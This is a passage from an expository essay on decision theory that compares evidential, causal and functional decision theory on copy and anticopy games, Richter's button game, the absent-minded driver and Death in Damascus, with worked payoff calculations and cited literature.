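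That reply doesn't turn a single Newcomb problem into a game between two players. The predictor gains and loses nothing, so she has no best response to anything you do. The three theories don't need her to have one, because their formulas use only the probability of each forecast. Her lack of interests also makes an anticopy more plausible. The last row of the table has the same payoffs as the mutual-benefit game, but a forecast replaces the other player, so there is no need to explain why a player would want to do the opposite of what you do.

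For an FDT agent, however, the means of prediction can affect the choice, so the reply that they make no difference is too strong. If the predictor runs the agent's procedure and reverses the answer, the agent one-boxes under the reversed rule. If she relies on school records, her forecast may only be correlated with the choice, as the lesion is with smoking, and the agent would then take both boxes, however reliably wrong she was.

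## Matching pennies with a copy and with an anticopy

In the games so far, one act paid $1,000 more than the other whatever the other party did. The two penny games in *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories* have no such bonus. Two players each choose heads or tails without communicating. In the matching game, both win one unit if they choose the same side and nothing if they don't. In the differing game, both win one unit if they choose different sides. (In the traditional game of matching pennies, one player wins when the coins match and the other when they differ. Here the players always win or lose together.)

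Your expected winnings depend only on the match rate. They are q in the matching game and 1 − q in the differing game.

| | Facing a copy | Facing an anticopy | Facing an independent fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching game | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Differing game | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

An EDT agent facing a copy or an anticopy assigns heads and tails the same value, either 1 or 0. So does an FDT agent, if the other party's choice depends on the agent's procedure. When the agent and its copy both want to match, any tie-breaking rule works. For example, the agent can pick heads because it comes first alphabetically, and the copy will pick heads for the same reason.

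A CDT agent compares the probability that the other party plays heads with the probability that it plays tails. In the matching game with a copy, an agent who expects to play heads also expects the copy to play heads, and so has a reason to play heads. In the differing game with a copy, the decision is unstable because the copy switches whenever the agent does. The matching game with an anticopy is unstable in the same way.

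Tossing a coin can help in the differing game. If you toss one, your copy does too, and if the two results are independent, you differ half the time. EDT and FDT agents therefore prefer tossing, which is worth 1/2, to choosing a side, which is worth 0. A CDT agent never strictly prefers tossing, because it holds the other party's act fixed, and a fair toss is then worth the average of heads and tails, which can't be more than the better of the two.

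Even this depends on what the post calls a "nice" gamemaster, because identical copies in identical surroundings may get identical results from their random number generators. If that happens, they lose the differing game whatever they do.

### The argument from renaming

The post objects to superrationality, Douglas Hofstadter's name for the reasoning that leads twins to cooperate. As LessWrong's *Superrationality* explains, Hofstadter never published a full theory, but his examples suggest that players in a symmetric game should reason as if they controlled the other player's policy. Yudkowsky shared the intuition behind this principle and developed it in FDT, so an objection to the principle may also apply to FDT.

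The matching game and the differing game are the same apart from the labels on one player's options. Suppose we swap the names of player 2's options in the matching game, so that his heads is called "tails" and his tails "heads", but keep every payoff attached to the same physical act. Two players who used to win by both choosing heads now win by choosing "heads" and "tails", as the rule of the differing game requires.

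Such names make no difference in classical game theory. Its main tool is the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player would gain by changing strategy alone. The matching game has three equilibria: both players play heads, both play tails, or both toss fair coins. They are worth 1, 1 and 1/2 to each player. The differing game also has three, with the same values: the first player plays heads and the second tails, the reverse, or both toss fair coins. The relabelling turns each equilibrium of one game into an equilibrium of the other.

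If you reason from the fact that you face a copy, your expected payoff is 1 in the matching game and at most 1/2 in the differing game. The post concludes that superrationality "must treat options differently depending on how they're named".

The post's author doesn't think either piece of reasoning is wrong, or that a better theory could avoid the result. Whatever rationality turns out to be, you will win the matching game with your copy but won't reliably win the differing game. The author is arguing against the hope that theories of this kind would lead to a neater game theory, in which rational players always reach a unique solution that nobody could improve on without making somebody worse off. The author thinks such a theory is less neat than the classical one if even names affect its results.

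### Renaming the copy relation as well

A reply in the thread uses the mathematical idea of an isomorphism. Two structures count as the same only if some mapping between them preserves every relevant feature. Here, those features include which of the copy's options corresponds to which of yours.

If player 2 is a copy, renaming his options turns him into an anticopy, as it did with the twin in the prisoner's dilemma. The matching game with a copy then becomes the differing game with an anticopy, both worth 1, and the differing game with a copy becomes the matching game with an anticopy, both worth 0. In general, renaming one player's options replaces q with 1 − q and swaps the two rules for winning, so your expected winnings stay the same.

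The post swaps the rules but keeps q at 1. This describes a new situation, in which the other player's physical behavior relates differently to the winning acts.

The post objects that this sort of reply is too easy, since someone could defend the claim that the right choice in the prisoner's dilemma depends on sunspots by adding sunspots to the description of the game. But the copy relation, unlike sunspots, affects the payoff you should expect, because it determines which cells of the table can occur. It isn't a late addition either, since the formulas for EDT and FDT have always needed a probability for the other party's act given yours, which a table of payoffs doesn't supply.

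Insisting that the games are different problems has a drawback, because we then have to apply the same standard elsewhere. Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, presents an argument that could be taken to show that every decision theory is sometimes outperformed by another. One response depends on what makes two decision problems equivalent. Skalse points out that the answer that would block the argument would also affect how we compare theories in familiar cases such as Newcomb's problem.

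### What the names do

Whether another player is your copy or your anticopy can depend on how the options are named. Suppose a referee swaps the words "heads" and "tails" on your copy's penny. You both choose by reading the words, and you both choose the side labeled "heads". You have then chosen the same word but opposite physical sides, so the other player is a copy if we compare words and an anticopy if we compare sides. In the matching game, you both win only if the referee compares words.

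Whether the other party is a copy or an anticopy thus depends on how you pair your options with theirs. The distinction isn't arbitrary, though, because once you know what the referee compares, there is a fact about whether the other party will match you in the way the game rewards.

However, you may not be able to work out from the payoffs which pairing a copy will follow. In the prisoner's dilemma you usually can, because cooperating helps the other player at your own expense, and two players who reason alike from the payoffs could recognise that act even if they had different names for it. In the penny games, the payoffs don't distinguish heads from tails, so if both players reasoned from the payoffs alone, neither would have any basis for choosing a side.

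Suppose each player has two unmarked buttons, one for heads and one for tails, and the organisers shuffle their order separately for each player. If you and your copy both press the left button, you match half the time, so the matching game and the differing game are both worth 1/2. A copy guarantees success in the matching game only when you can both see the names, or some other feature that distinguishes the options in the same way for each of you. The names matter because the players use them to choose, even though a game theorist can treat them as disposable labels.

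The renaming argument counts against the ambitious view that players can work out what to do from just a payoff table and the information that they are equally rational. It doesn't seem to reveal a flaw in the advice that EDT or FDT gives.

### Numbers and messages

Another commenter points out that the players can choose differently if each sees its own player number. Both can follow the policy "player 1 picks heads and player 2 picks tails". They then win the differing game every time, because they run the same procedure on different inputs.

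The post's author replies that the examples assume identical players in identical surroundings, because only then is the same choice guaranteed. If the twins in the prisoner's dilemma could see numbers, they might not choose alike either. The guarantee is indeed fragile, but the twins can still have reason to cooperate if they choose a policy before they know their numbers. A policy that tells both to cooperate gets each of them $1,000,000, while one that tells one twin to defect and the other to cooperate gets them an average of only $500,500.

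A commenter who works with distributed computing, where many processors run the same program, compares the two games to two standard problems in that field. One is agreement, which means getting identical processors to settle on the same value, and the other is symmetry breaking, which means getting them to settle on different values. The commenter doesn't find it odd that the two problems have different solutions. *Perfect Symmetry Breaking with Quantum Computers* (Gidney, 2014) describes a common way to break symmetry, in which two machines each toss a coin and announce the result, repeating until the results differ. The chance that they are still tied after k rounds is 1/2ᵏ.

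The post's author objects that messages are useless between perfect copies, since you can work out what your copy will send by asking what you would send. That is right if their coins always land alike. If the coins are independent, the copies can get different results and use messages to compare them, so the commenter's method works. Each player tosses a coin n times to produce a number, and they exchange numbers. The player with the smaller number takes one side and the other player takes the opposite side. If the numbers are equal, each player chooses a side by tossing again. With ten tosses, they fail on average once in 2,048 games.

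### Reversing an act and reversing a probability

The idea of an anticopy is ambiguous if you decide by tossing a coin. The anticopy could reverse the result of your toss, or it could reverse only your tendency to play heads.

An act-reversing anticopy does the opposite of whatever you do, even if you decide by tossing a coin. It therefore always wins when its goal is to differ from you and always loses when its goal is to match you. Reversing your act this way is hard unless your act causes its act, because the anticopy has to know how your coin will land. It could know this if you use a random number generator as your coin and it runs the same generator from the same starting point.

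If you play heads with probability p, a probability-reversing anticopy plays heads with probability 1 − p. It tosses its own coin, so it needs no access to yours, and it doesn't need to know p. For example, a predictor could simulate you, let the simulation toss an independent coin, and do the opposite of what the simulation does.

You differ from this anticopy in two ways. You play heads and it plays tails with probability p × p, and you play tails and it plays heads with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p). The total is

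p² + (1 − p)² = 1/2 + 2(p − 1/2)².

This probability is 1 if you are certain to play one side, 0.82 if p is 0.9, and 1/2 if you toss a fair coin. There are also two kinds of copy. A copy whose coin always lands as yours does will always match you, while a copy with its own coin matches you with probability p² + (1 − p)². The winnings in each case are as follows.

| Other party | Matching game | Differing game |
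|---|---|---|
| Copy, coin lands as yours does | 1 | 0 |
| Copy with its own coin | p² + (1 − p)² | 2p(1 − p) |
| Anticopy that reverses your probability | 2p(1 − p) | p² + (1 − p)² |
| Anticopy that reverses your act | 0 | 1 |

In the matching game, a fair coin raises your winnings from 0 to 1/2 against a probability-reversing anticopy, and does nothing for you against an act-reversing one. In the differing game, you should choose a side outright against a probability-reversing anticopy, because a fair coin throws away half your winnings. Against an act-reversing one it makes no difference. (With unequal payoffs, the best probability may not be one half.)

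A single match rate no longer describes the other party once you randomise. Suppose you play heads with probability p = 0.9, so that a probability-reversing anticopy plays tails 90% of the time. You then match with probability 0.1 if your coin lands heads and 0.9 if it lands tails. Once you have settled on p, how your coin lands is no evidence about how the other coin lands, as in Neal's example of the players who use chance devices. An EDT agent's evidence about the anticopy therefore comes from its choice of p and not from its final act, so it has to compare values of p.

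The kind of anticopy makes no difference in the mutual-benefit game. There, your act and the other party's each add a fixed amount to your winnings, so your expected winnings depend on how likely each act is, not on how often the two acts coincide. If you toss a fair coin against an act-reversing anticopy, you get $1,000 half the time and $1,000,000 half the time, an average of $500,500. Against a probability-reversing anticopy, all four combinations of acts are equally likely, and the average is the same. For an EDT agent, doing B for certain is still better than tossing the coin, whichever anticopy it faces. The kind of anticopy also makes no difference in the twin dilemma or Newcomb's problem, because their payoffs add up in the same way. It matters in the penny games because what you gain from playing heads depends on what the other party plays.

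## Richter's button: wanting a copy to act differently

In the penny games, it made no difference which way you and a copy matched. In a game that the philosopher Reed Richter devised in the 1980s, one kind of match is slightly disappointing and the other is ruinous. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Ah, sh, push it!*, a blog post from 2008, gives the payoffs in euros. You and another person sit in separate rooms, each with a button, and have ten minutes to decide whether to push it. You receive:

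| | Other pushes | Other doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| You push | 10 | 100 |
| You don't push | 100 | −1,000 |

The other person always receives the same amount as you, so neither of you can gain at the other's expense.

Against a perfect anticopy, exactly one of you pushes the button, and you each get 100 euros whatever you do. If the anticopy sometimes makes the same choice as you, pushing is safer. When this happens with probability q, an EDT agent values pushing at 100 − 90q euros and not pushing at 100 − 1,100q euros, so it prefers to push whenever q is above zero. At q = 0.01, pushing is worth 99.10 euros and not pushing is worth 89 euros.

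Against a perfect copy, you get 10 euros if you push and lose 1,000 if you don't. EDT and FDT agents push, and Schwarz thinks it would be crazy not to.

### CDT's balance point

Let p be a CDT agent's probability that the other party pushes. The agent's values are:

- Push: 10p + 100(1 − p) = 100 − 90p
- Don't push: 100p − 1,000(1 − p) = 1,100p − 1,000

These are equal when p = 1,100/1,190, or about 0.924. The agent prefers to push when p is below this value and not to push when it is above.

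If the other party is a copy, p is also the agent's probability that it will push its own button. An agent that is sure it will push expects the copy to push too, so it values pushing at 10 euros and not pushing at 100. But if it becomes sure it won't push, it expects the copy not to push either, and pushing looks better by 1,100 euros. The decision is stable only when p is 0.924.

At the balance point, the agent values each option at about 16.8 euros. Neither option can yield that against a perfect copy, because pushing always brings 10 euros and not pushing always loses 1,000. An agent who is 92.4% sure of pushing should expect to lose about 66 euros on average. Carlsmith's complaint about CDT's arithmetic applies here too, but the result is worse because CDT is now indifferent between gaining 10 euros and losing 1,000.

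To Schwarz, pushing seems clearly better here, so he rejects some philosophers' view that every option in an unstable problem is equally rational or irrational. He suggests that someone who doesn't push either has failed to maximise expected payoff or is overconfident that the partner will push. Such confidence is especially strange in someone who is thinking of not pushing and knows that a duplicate will do the same. This explains what is wrong with most people who don't push, but it doesn't cover an agent at the balance point, who may not push despite maximising expected payoff and not being overconfident.

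### Richter's reply

Richter replied in the post's comments in July 2008. He asked why you couldn't be highly confident that you and your clone will both push. Suppose you both make your living from this game and have both pushed in each of a thousand rounds. When you feel the urge to make your 10 euros, you can be confident that your clone feels it too. But you can't use CDT to conclude that pushing maximises expected utility, because once you are confident that you will push, CDT favours not pushing. Richter concluded that if you decide to push, knowing that you will, you have given up CDT as a definition of rational choice.

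Schwarz agreed but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that if we want to keep simple CDT, we can't assume that someone facing this decision can rationally be both confident and reflective about what they will do. He found this peculiar but not so bad. The more confident you are that you will push, the more confident you should be that you would be better off not pushing, which should make you at least somewhat inclined not to push.

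Schwarz then raised a difficulty for his own view. When you finally act, you have to become certain of one option, and if you have been reflective until then, CDT says it doesn't matter which. He admitted there was "certainly something bad about this". He could reply only by appealing to randomising, or by making decision theory a theory of rational beliefs about action rather than of rational action.

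After a thousand rounds in Richter's example, each player has earned 10,000 euros by always pushing. That record is strong evidence that the other player will push again, so a CDT agent who accepts this evidence doesn't push in the next round, and both players lose 1,000 euros. Schwarz's point about inclination is sound when the partner's choice is independent of yours, but applying it to a clone requires holding the clone's act fixed, which Richter rejects.

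### An ideally rational partner

Schwarz also describes a variant that is a problem for EDT, in which your partner may not be a copy but is ideally rational and certain that you are too.

Suppose it can be rational not to push. Then your partner might not push, and the risk of losing 1,000 euros makes it irrational for you not to push, which contradicts the supposition. Schwarz says that even a slight risk is enough, but by the figures above the risk has to exceed about 7.6%. Now suppose that only pushing is rational. Then your partner will certainly push, so you can get 100 euros instead of 10 by not pushing, even though not pushing is supposed to be irrational.

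An EDT agent can't avoid this problem by treating its own act as evidence. Your not pushing shows that a copy won't push either, but with the ideal partner it shows only that you are irrational, and you still know that he will do what is rational. So if pushing is the only rational act, EDT also favours not pushing. An FDT agent is in the same position unless its partner's choice depends on the same procedure as its own, and the fact that both are rational doesn't guarantee that.

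Richter accepted something like this conclusion. His dissertation, *Rational Choice and Expected Utility* (1985), defends the "surprising finding" that, in one clear sense, rationality need not require agents to choose the option they can determine has the highest payoff. Schwarz takes the same result as a reason to deny that pushing is the only rational choice.

He considers whether reasonable beliefs could settle the matter. Suppose that ideally rational people all assign the same probability z to their partner's pushing. If z is below the balance point, each can work out that the other will certainly push, so z should be 1. If z is above it, each can work out that the other won't, so z should be 0. At the balance point, the partner could do either, and it is hard to see what would justify that exact probability. One possible justification is that both players use chance devices set to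 push 92.4% of the time.

### What independent randomising gains

Suppose you and your copy each push with probability x, using devices whose results are independent. Your average winnings are

10x² + 200x(1 − x) − 1,000(1 − x)² = 2,200x − 1,190x² − 1,000.

This average is highest, at about 16.8 euros, when x = 1,100/1,190, or about 0.924, which is also CDT's balance point. You both push about 85.4% of the time, exactly one of you pushes 14.0% of the time, and neither pushes 0.6% of the time. On average, the 100 euros you get when exactly one of you pushes outweighs the 1,000 you lose when neither does, because the loss is so rare.

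If the copies' devices always give the same result, randomising only adds a chance of disaster.

| Probability of pushing | Average with independent results | Average with identical results |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −197.5 | −495 |
| 0.9 | 16.1 | −91 |
| 0.924 | 16.8 | −66.4 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |

You may not know which column applies. If the devices give identical results with probability s and are otherwise independent, lowering x slightly below 1 raises your average only if s is less than 180/1,190, or about 15%. If s is higher, you should simply push. EDT and FDT agents facing a copy would follow this advice.

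In *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, Harper (1986) uses randomising to defend CDT against Richter. An option is ratifiable if, assuming you have chosen it, no alternative looks better. He proposes that a CDT agent choose only among ratifiable options, when there are any. Neither pushing nor not pushing is ratifiable here, but pushing with probability 0.9244 is. Harper calls this stable mixture "exactly the right thing to do".

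Harper points out another advantage of the mixture. It is worth 16.8 euros on average whatever probability of pushing the other player chooses, as long as the devices are independent. If the other player always pushes, you get 10 euros 92.4% of the time and 100 euros the rest of the time. If the other player never pushes, you usually get 100 euros and occasionally lose 1,000.

Harper also suggests that you might not need a physical device. He draws on Brian Skyrms's account of deliberation, in which you lean toward an option, revise your beliefs about the other player, and then recalculate. In Richter's game you get stuck at 0.9244, and if something then forced you to choose, your reasoning would have turned you into a chance device. That is little help against a deterministic duplicate, which would get stuck at the same point and then make the same choice as you. Harper's figure of 16.8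 assumes that the partner copies the mixture but gets independent results, whereas Schwarz's duplicates match in every detail.

### Why the optimum is also the balance point

The best shared probability of pushing is also CDT's balance point because the players' payoffs are the same. If you and your copy both raise your probability slightly, your average winnings change by the sum of two equal effects, one from each increase. At the best shared probability, that sum is zero, so each effect is zero. If you alone change your probability, your average winnings change at a constant rate, so a larger change wouldn't help either.

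Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, prove more generally that if interchangeable players always receive the same payoff, any shared strategy that no small joint change can improve is a Nash equilibrium. In one of their examples, two identical self-driving taxis have one group of passengers to take home and another to take to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis make different trips and 1 if they make the same trip. If they must use the same strategy, their best option is for each to toss a fair coin. This gives an expected payoff of 1.5, which neither taxi can increase by changing its strategy alone.

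The converse is false because a balance point can be a bad policy. In another version of the taxi game, each group is so large that it needs both taxis, which gives the taxis the same payoffs as the matching game with pennies. Tossing fair coins is still a balance point, but it is worth half as much as going to the same place for certain.

Randomising is not always worth trying, even when the best result requires players to act differently. Emmons and colleagues describe ten robots that each get 1 if they all choose action *a*, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses *b* and the rest choose *c*. If every robot chooses *b* with probability 0.1 and *c* otherwise, exactly one chooses *b* only about 39% of the time. They get nothing the rest of the time, so they do better if they all choose *a*.

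The theorem also shows why randomising can't reconcile the theories in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation is the best shared policy, but the twins' payoffs differ when only one defects, so a CDT agent can still gain by defecting.

### Schwarz's smaller game

Schwarz posed a similar game with smaller numbers in *A puzzle for causal decision theory*, a month before he found Richter's version. Two players each choose option 1 or option 2. If they choose differently, each gets 2. If both choose option 1, each gets nothing, and if both choose option 2, each gets 1.

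Perfect duplicates should apparently choose option 2, since a payoff of 1 is better than nothing. Schwarz found this more obvious than one-boxing against a perfect predictor, and wanted CDT to recommend it, but couldn't see how it could. Suppose both players choose option 2. Under CDT, we work out what would have happened if one of them had chosen option 1 by imagining a small miracle in that player's brain. We have no reason to imagine a matching miracle in the other player's brain, so the players would have chosen differently and got a payoff of 2. Schwarz wondered whether it is legitimate to recommend a move because it would probably lead to a result that you are certain will never occur.

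If each player independently chooses option 2 with probability c, the average payoff is

2 × 2c(1 − c) + c² = 4c − 3c².

A commenter on Schwarz's post calculated that a fair coin is worth 1.25. The best value is 4/3, when each player chooses option 2 with probability c = 2/3. This is also CDT's balance point, because option 1 is worth 2c and option 2 is worth 2 − c, which are equal when c = 2/3. The commenter added that the coin wouldn't help perfect duplicates, because their tosses would always match. At c = 2/3, matching results would average only 2/3, less than the players get by choosing option 2 outright.

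### The absent-minded driver

The same formula appears in a problem about one forgetful person. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) describe a driver who must leave the highway at the second exit to get home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and if he takes neither exit he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one.

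If he plans to exit, he takes the first exit and gets 0. If he plans to continue, he reaches the motel and gets 1. If he continues with probability c at each intersection, he gets home with probability c(1 − c) and reaches the motel with probability c². His average payoff is 4c(1 − c) + c², or 4c − 3c², as in Schwarz's game. To maximize it, he should continue with probability 2/3.

The driver's decisions at the two intersections are like the choices of two copies, with continuing as option 2 and exiting as option 1. When Schwarz's players choose differently, they get 2 whichever one chooses option 1, whereas the driver gets 4 if he exits at the second intersection and nothing if he exits at the first. The two kinds of mismatch are equally likely when both choices use the same probability, so the average payoffs are equal. Piccione and Rubinstein also mention an older interpretation, by J.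 R. Isbell, in which the decision maker is an organisation whose agents have the same interests and act at different times.

The driver gains nothing by tossing a coin once before setting out, because he then follows one of the two fixed plans, and neither is worth more than 1. He needs an independent toss at each intersection. Copies whose devices always agree have the same problem as a driver who tosses only once.

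Piccione and Rubinstein are mainly interested in an apparent conflict between planning and acting. A driver who can't randomise should plan to continue. When he reaches an intersection, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting now has an expected value of 2, which is more than he would get at the motel. But his decision is unstable, like the decision about the button. If he is someone who exits, he can't have passed an intersection already, so he must be at the first one, where he should continue.

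He still faces a version of the conflict when he can randomise. The best plan takes him to the first intersection every time and to the second two-thirds of the time, so he thinks there is a 3/5 chance that he is at the first. If he assumes that whatever probability he now adopts will apply at both intersections, he wants to continue with probability only 1/3.

The conflict disappears if he holds fixed what his "twin-self" would do at the other intersection. Exiting is then worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 2 at the first intersection and 1 at the second, which averages to 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) calls a strategy a CDT equilibrium if the agent cannot gain by deviating from it just once.

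Piccione and Rubinstein don't think either way of reasoning is always right. Aumann, Hart and Perry reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the driver faces different considerations when planning and when acting, but there is no paradox. The answer also depends on how the driver assigns probabilities to the intersections. Schwarz uses a different method in *Absentmindedness and persistent instability*, under which the driver's decision stays unstable even when the driver can toss a coin. Copies in separate rooms avoid this complication because each makes one choice and doesn't have to wonder whether it has already made another.

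### How identical agents can become different

The button players get only 16.8 of a possible 100 euros if they randomise without communicating. They can get nearly all of it with Gidney's method for breaking symmetry, in which they exchange independent random bits (0 or 1) until the two bits differ. The player with 1 then pushes the button and the other doesn't. Computer scientists call this kind of task leader election, because identical processors have to agree on which of them will play a special role.

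The players need two rounds on average. If they have time for only k rounds, and push with probability 0.924 if the bits match every time, their average winnings are 100 − 83.2/2ᵏ euros. That is 58.4 euros with one round and 99.9 with ten. CDT agents would also keep to the arrangement once the bits differ. The player whose bit is 1 gets 100 euros by pushing and would expect to lose 1,000 by not pushing, while the other gets 100 euros by not pushing and would expect only 10 by pushing.

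A long run of ties suggests that the bits aren't independent. If you start out 99% sure that they are independent, and think that otherwise they will always be identical, four ties raise the probability that they are identical from 1% to about 14%. A fifth raises it to about 24%, which is above the 15% limit, so if you run out of time after five ties, it is better to push for certain.

Positions can serve the same purpose as the player numbers in the penny games. If both players know that one is in the north room and the other is in the south room, the policy "push if you are in the north room" gets them 100 euros each without any messages. Emmons and colleagues note that physical agents can never have exactly the same location, though software agents may have identical starting conditions.

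A difference in position helps only if the players can detect it and know how their positions are related. Suppose your room is red, and you know only that the other room is equally likely to be red or blue. If each of you pushes only if your room is red, this is like each tossing a coin to decide, and you risk losing 1,000 euros.

None of these methods works for the duplicates in Schwarz's example. They are the same atom for atom, their situations are perfect duplicates, and the universe is deterministic, so their bits match in every round. The players can therefore do no better than to push and take 10 euros each. If the universe were not deterministic, two identical devices could give different results.

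## Predictors who put the prize where you do not choose

In Richter's game, you and the other player both gain when your choices differ. With a hostile predictor, such as one who puts a prize in whichever box she expects you not to open, you would also gain by doing something she doesn't expect, but she does not want you to succeed. Unlike the always-wrong predictor, she predicts your choice correctly.

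### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced the best-known example in 1978, adapting an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because he knew they were due to meet in Aleppo.

In Gibbard and Harper's version, Death works from an appointment book based on highly reliable predictions made weeks earlier. You die if and only if the book names the city you are in. You can't change the entry, but going to a city is strong evidence that the book names it. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, notes that the "mean demon" in a 1982 paper by Brian Skyrms has the same form.

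In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) assume that you value your life at $1,000, fleeing costs $1, and Death is a perfect predictor.

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| You stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000 |
| You flee to Aleppo | $999 | −$1 |

Let p be a CDT agent's probability that it will stay. Since Death is never wrong, p is also the probability that he will be in Damascus. The agent's values are:

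- Stay: $1,000 × (1 − p)
- Flee: $1,000 × p − $1

The two values are equal when p = 1,001/2,000, or 0.5005. An agent that is 90% sure of staying values staying at $100 and fleeing at $899, so it has a reason to flee. If it becomes sure that it will flee, it values fleeing at −$1 and staying at $1,000. Whichever city the agent is sure it will choose, the other one looks about $1,000 better.

At the balance point, the agent values each city at $499.50, although it will die in either. An EDT agent expects $0 from staying and −$1 from fleeing, so it stays. An FDT agent also stays. Soares and Levinstein explain that Death in effect runs the agent's decision procedure, so if the procedure returned "flee", Death would be in Aleppo too.

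If Death predicts correctly with probability q wherever you go, the trip never improves your chances, so an EDT agent stays whatever q is. A CDT agent's decision is unstable only if q is above 0.5005. Below that, an agent that is sure it will stay finds staying at least as good as fleeing. The threshold is the same as in the twin dilemma because the small amount is again a thousandth of the large one.

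### Deliberating until beliefs settle

Many causal decision theorists reply that the agent should deliberate in the way Skyrms describes instead of acting on its first calculation. After each calculation, it should revise its beliefs about itself and Death. If it revises them gradually enough, it ends up at the balance point, but it would go back and forth forever if it became certain each time that it would choose the act that looked better.

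James Joyce argues that the agent must go through this process because the results of its own calculations are freely available information that bears on the choice. In his view, once the agent reaches the balance point, it may choose either act. Frank Arntzenius holds that an ideally rational agent would be at the balance point from the start and should choose at random, with probabilities that match its beliefs.

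Armendt defends a simpler view, on which CDT endorses whichever act looks best given the agent's beliefs at that moment, whether or not those beliefs have settled. Thinking takes time, and the balance point can be hard to calculate when a problem is less symmetrical than this one. But an agent who can see where its deliberation is heading knows that it will end in a tie, so Armendt advises it to "just pick".

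Soares and Levinstein object that a CDT agent may then pay for a useless journey. They assume that the agent stays with probability 0.5005 and flees with probability 0.4995, since its beliefs about itself would otherwise be badly calibrated. It can do this by tossing a coin in its head, but Death foresees how the coin lands, so the agent dies every time and pays a dollar just under half the time. On Joyce's view, however, the agent could also permissibly stay every time, so the example shows that his version of CDT permits the waste but does not require it.

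In *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, an exchange published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a correspondent of Soares's raises a different worry: the problem of facing Death may be inconsistent, so perhaps CDT shouldn't be blamed for handling it badly. Game theorists normally assume that players have correct expectations and respond to them in the best way, and a CDT agent facing Death can't do both.

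Soares replies that the phrase "the best response" already assumes CDT's way of working out what would happen otherwise. Under FDT, staying is the best response to the belief that you will stay, because Death would also have been in Aleppo if you had fled. The correspondent finds it strange to reason about escaping a perfect predictor. Soares accepts that an agent has to consider impossibilities, since a deterministic agent considers several acts but can perform only one. He thinks CDT uses the wrong impossibility, one in which the agent's choice changes but Death's forecast does not.

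### Permissions that lapse when used

Schwarz's difficulty about the button is that an agent has to become certain of one option when it acts. Letting its beliefs settle doesn't remove this difficulty, because as soon as the agent sets out for one city, the other looks better again.

In *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, Gallow calls a decision self-frustrating if you know that, whichever of two acts you choose, the other would have been better. Such a decision doesn't require a predictor. Suppose you travel back in time to save the library of Alexandria. One of two generals has orders to burn it, and you can stop only one of them. You know from history that the library burns, so if you stop the general on the left, the one on the right must have had the orders, and vice versa. If you think you will probably stop the general on the right, CDT recommends stopping the one on the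 left. Once you start to do so, it recommends stopping the one on the right.

Gallow objects that "a permission which is retracted whenever it is exercised is not a genuine permission". Armendt answers a similar complaint by comparing CDT to an adviser who receives a stream of relevant information, and who can change his advice without admitting that the earlier advice was wrong. This explains well why the advice changes during deliberation. But in Damascus, the new information is that you are taking the advice. An adviser who always changed his mind on hearing that you had listened to him would be little help, however good his reasons were each time. Armendt accepts that you will have grounds for regret whatever you do, but denies that this makes the act irrational.

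Gallow is interested in theories whose advice doesn't depend on how likely you think you are to do each act. EDT is one such theory. Another counts an act as rational if some balance point gives it a positive probability. On that theory, you may go to either city, and this is still true as you leave.

Suppose someone offers to bet you that the world will end tonight. If it does, no money changes hands, so it seems you can decide by considering only what happens if it doesn't. The Sure Thing Principle allows this reasoning whenever your choice has no influence on the event. Orthodox CDT satisfies the principle, but Gallow proves that, given some modest further assumptions, no stable theory can. Removing CDT's instability therefore means giving up something that many people find just as plausible as stability.

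### Paying for a coin

Arif Ahmed's paper *Dicing with Death* (2014) gives the traveller a way to become unpredictable. In Soares and Levinstein's version, the journey to Aleppo is free, and a man offers to sell you a fair coin for $1. Death can foresee whether you will buy the coin but not how it will land. You have an even chance of surviving if you buy it and use it to choose your city, but otherwise Death will certainly find you.

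An EDT agent values either city at $0 and the coin at $499 after subtracting its price, so it buys the coin. Soares and Levinstein don't give the calculation for FDT, but the result is the same, because the agent's procedure determines whether Death expects a toss but doesn't affect where the coin sends the agent. An EDT or FDT agent would pay anything up to $500 for the coin.

A CDT agent doesn't buy the coin even for a dollar. Wherever it thinks Death is, its values for the two cities add up to $1,000, so at least one city is worth $500 or more. Buying the coin is worth $499 after subtracting the dollar. If the coin were free, the agent would at best be indifferent to it.

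*Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* (Solomon 2025) defends indifference to a free coin. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that Death will be in Aleppo. If he is there, tossing the coin instead of going to Aleppo lowers your chance of dying from 1 to 0.5. If he is in Damascus, tossing the coin raises it from 0 to 0.5. You can't tell where he is, so the coin seems as likely to hurt you as to help you.

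That is right for someone who doesn't know where he is going. But a man who knows he is on the road to Aleppo, and trusts Death's forecasts, should be nearly certain that Death is in Aleppo. For him the coin is clearly an improvement. A CDT agent would answer that turning back to Damascus is better still. But once he has turned back, he should be just as certain that Death is in Damascus, and if he never uses the coin, he will die wherever he stops.

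Soares and Levinstein allow that some other version of CDT might buy the coin, so they offer a case they think no standard version can handle. In Death on Olympus, you can go to Aleppo or Damascus for free or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If you die on the mountain, you get to talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501 to you. So climbing is worth $500 if Death is there and −$1 if he isn't.

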